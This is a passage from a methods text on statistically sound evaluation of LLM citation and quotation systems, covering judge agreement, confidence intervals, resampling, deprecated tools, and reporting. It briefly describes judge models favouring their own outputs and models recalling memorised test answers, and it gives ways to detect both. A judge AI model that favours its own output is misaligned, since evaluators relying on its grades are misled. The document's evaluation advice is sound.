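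A second judge model cannot replace human labels. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 claims, their agreement with each other beyond chance was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. Judge models may share the same mistakes, which also weakens a check by Zhang and colleagues, who found that four judge models ranked three quotation systems in the same order.

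The safest approach is to label a sample of one's own data and test a few scorers on it. With 60 supported and 60 unsupported claims, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.08. That is precise enough to detect a scorer that does no better than chance, but not to choose between scorers at 0.80 and 0.84. The evaluator also needs to use these labels to set the cut-off for counting a claim as supported, because a scorer can rank claims well and still report the wrong percentage as supported.

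### Margins of error

Even a valid score varies with the passages that happen to be in the test. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent contexts, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets them out, are

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\qquad p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

GPT-4o's authenticity score of 0.79 on QUILL's 600 contexts has a standard error of 0.017, which gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Mixture-7B-v0.2 scored 0.77. If the scores came from separate sets of contexts, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of 4.7 points, too large to tell which model is better.

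However, both models answered the same contexts, which allows a more sensitive paired test. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements, the contexts where one model gave a genuine quotation and the other did not. A lead of 0.02 on 600 contexts means that GPT-4o was the only model to give a genuine quotation in 12 more contexts than Mixture-7B-v0.2 was. The next table shows how the p-value depends on the number of disagreements. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good.

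| Contexts where the models differ | Only GPT-4o genuine | Only Mixture-7B-v0.2 genuine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 26 | 14 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 106 | 94 | 0.44 |

The lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the two models differed on about 30 contexts or fewer. Xiao and colleagues do not report this number, but it would be about 206 if the models' failures were unrelated. Models from different companies are unlikely to fail on almost exactly the same contexts, so the two scores are best treated as a tie. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take about 6,700 contexts per model in an unpaired comparison.

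For scores that are not just 0 or 1, such as fit, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each context and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. Pairing the scores this way reduces the standard error most when both models tend to score high on the same contexts and low on the same contexts.

Comparing many models can also produce false positives. QUILL's eleven models form 55 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce two or three significant differences by chance. Holm's correction guards against this by holding the smallest p-value to 0.05/55, the next to 0.05/54 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied it to nine models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.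 A paired test might have shown some of these gaps to be significant, but the models' answers to individual questions were not public.

The simple formula also breaks down for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. For the clinical study's 30 confirmed verdicts of full support, it would give 100% with a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval instead:

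$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For a score of 30 out of 30, the confidence interval runs from 89% to 100%. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

None of these intervals account for the scorer's mistakes, so they also need the correction described earlier for a checker's error rates.

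### Resampling whole questions

The formulas above assume that every item is independent, but citations in the same answer usually are not. If a search returns poor sources for one question, several citations in that answer may fail together. Suppose a system gives five citations for each of 100 questions, and 80% of the citations are supported. Treating them as 500 independent items gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the five citations in each answer always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 100 independent items, and the margin would be 7.8 points. In most cases, the margin falls between these two values.

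In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

One way to get a realistic margin is to resample whole questions, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. Group all the citation verdicts by question.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each question brings all its citations with it.
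3. Recalculate the score on this new set.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

If a test has three questions, and 4 of 5, 1 of 1 and 2 of 6 citations in their answers are supported, the score is 7/12, or 58%. A draw that contains the first question once and the third twice gives a recalculated score of (4 + 2 + 2) / (5 + 6 + 6), or 47%. To compare two systems, the evaluator draws the same questions for both and records the difference between their scores in each draw.

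The score also depends on how the evaluator averages. Averaging the three answers' percentages gives 71% instead of 58%, because the answer with one good citation then counts as much as the answer with six. Either method is defensible, but resampling has to use the same method as the published score.

Sometimes the resampled group should be larger than a single question. In the clinical study, a difficult guideline subsection could affect all three of its questions, so resampling by subsection would be safer. Some of QUILL's contexts may also share a quotation. Xiao and colleagues analyse 275 quotations from the test set. If these were the only quotations behind the 600 contexts, the margin of error for GPT-4o could rise from 3.3 to as much as 4.8 points.

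Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow when a test had few items. They prefer Bayesian methods for small tests with grouped questions.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Generating several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with yes-or-no scores and evenly spread difficulty, generating four answers per question instead of one cuts the variance in half. When resampling, the evaluator must keep repeated answers to a question in the same group, since they do not count as new questions.

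### Tools that change or disappear

Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025* (2025) reported Microsoft's announcement that it would retire the Bing search service for developers on that date. Programs that got the counts for QUILL's novelty score or NovelQR's popularity score from that service would need another source.

The counts change even while a service is running. If a quotation with a perplexity of 40 goes from 1,000 to 2,000 results, its QUILL novelty score falls from 0.66 to 0.59. NovelQR is less sensitive because it gives popularity a weight of only 0.2. Replacing Bing with Google or Baidu reduced the share of passages with an annotator's choice in the top five from 70% to 69% or 68%. Zhang and colleagues collected their counts between February and April 2025 and stored them with the quotations, so others can repeat the calculation.

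Bibliographic databases also change as they add new works and correct old records. A reference that a checker could not find in January may have a record by June. The evaluator should therefore save the search results and their dates along with the verdicts.

Judge models can disappear as well. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company scheduled chatgpt-4o-latest for removal from its developer service on 17 February 2026. After such a removal, researchers who used the model as a judge can no longer repeat their grading. A dated model version is a better choice than a name that always points to the latest version, but it may also be removed.

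With a small set of human-labelled answers, an evaluator can change judges safely. Before switching, the evaluator grades the set with both the old and new judges and compares their grades with the human labels. If the new judge is stricter, the evaluator needs to regrade older systems before comparing them with newer ones.

### Self-grading and familiar tests

A model may favour its own output when it acts as a judge. In QUILL, GPT-4o extracts authors and sources from search results and is also one of the models under test. Extraction leaves less room for this bias than grading does, but GPT-4o could still misattribute a quotation in the same way in both roles.

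Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a comparison between their own system, NovelQR, and rivals that included a GPT-based ranking method. Any bias towards the GPT-based method would have hurt NovelQR, so it cannot explain NovelQR's lead. A possible bias that is harder to dismiss comes from the interpretations of the quotations, which the main text attributes to Qwen3-8B and an appendix attributes to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o wrote the interpretations that accompanied the quotations during grading, its grades were based partly on its own interpretations.

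An evaluator can test for favouritism by subtracting the human grade from the judge's grade for each answer. If the average difference is 0.4 points for the judge's own answers and 0.1 for other answers, the judge favours its own by about 0.3 points. Using a judge from a different company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though the two models may still have similar biases.

Tuning a system on the test data is another kind of circularity. Zhang and colleagues write that they chose NovelQR's weights on separate data, but the ratings for those weights are the same in the tuning table as in the main results, 3.81 for novelty and 4.50 for match. The two tables may therefore use the same passages. If so, the effect would be small, since the choice of weights hardly changed the ratings.

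A model that has memorised one of the web articles used for QUILL's contexts can recall the missing quotation instead of choosing one that fits. Xiao and colleagues also published the dataset, so newer models may have seen the answers there too. This could raise a newer model's authenticity score even if it is no better at quoting in new situations.

An evaluator can check for memorization by counting how often each model returns the exact quotation from the original article. A stronger test is to reword the contexts without changing their meaning and see whether the scores fall. Testing on articles published after a model's training ended is better still, provided the model cannot find them by searching the web.

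### What a report should state

Schreieder and colleagues found that many studies invent their own forms of human evaluation, which makes results hard to compare. A report of citation scores should give at least the following:

- the models and their versions, the prompts, and whether the models could search
- the number of questions, answers and citations
- the rule for each score, including cut-offs, partial credit and the method of averaging
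- the databases and search services, with the dates of the searches
- the scoring models, with their versions and prompts
- the number of human labels from the same kind of data, how well the raters agreed, and how well the score agreed with them
- the share of items without a verdict and how they were counted
- a 95% interval for each score, the unit of resampling, and a paired test for each claimed difference
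- any overlap between the systems under test and the judges, databases or training data

The evaluator should report the separate scores beside any combined score. If the evaluator also publishes the verdict for every citation, other researchers can apply a different rule or run a paired test without repeating the experiment.
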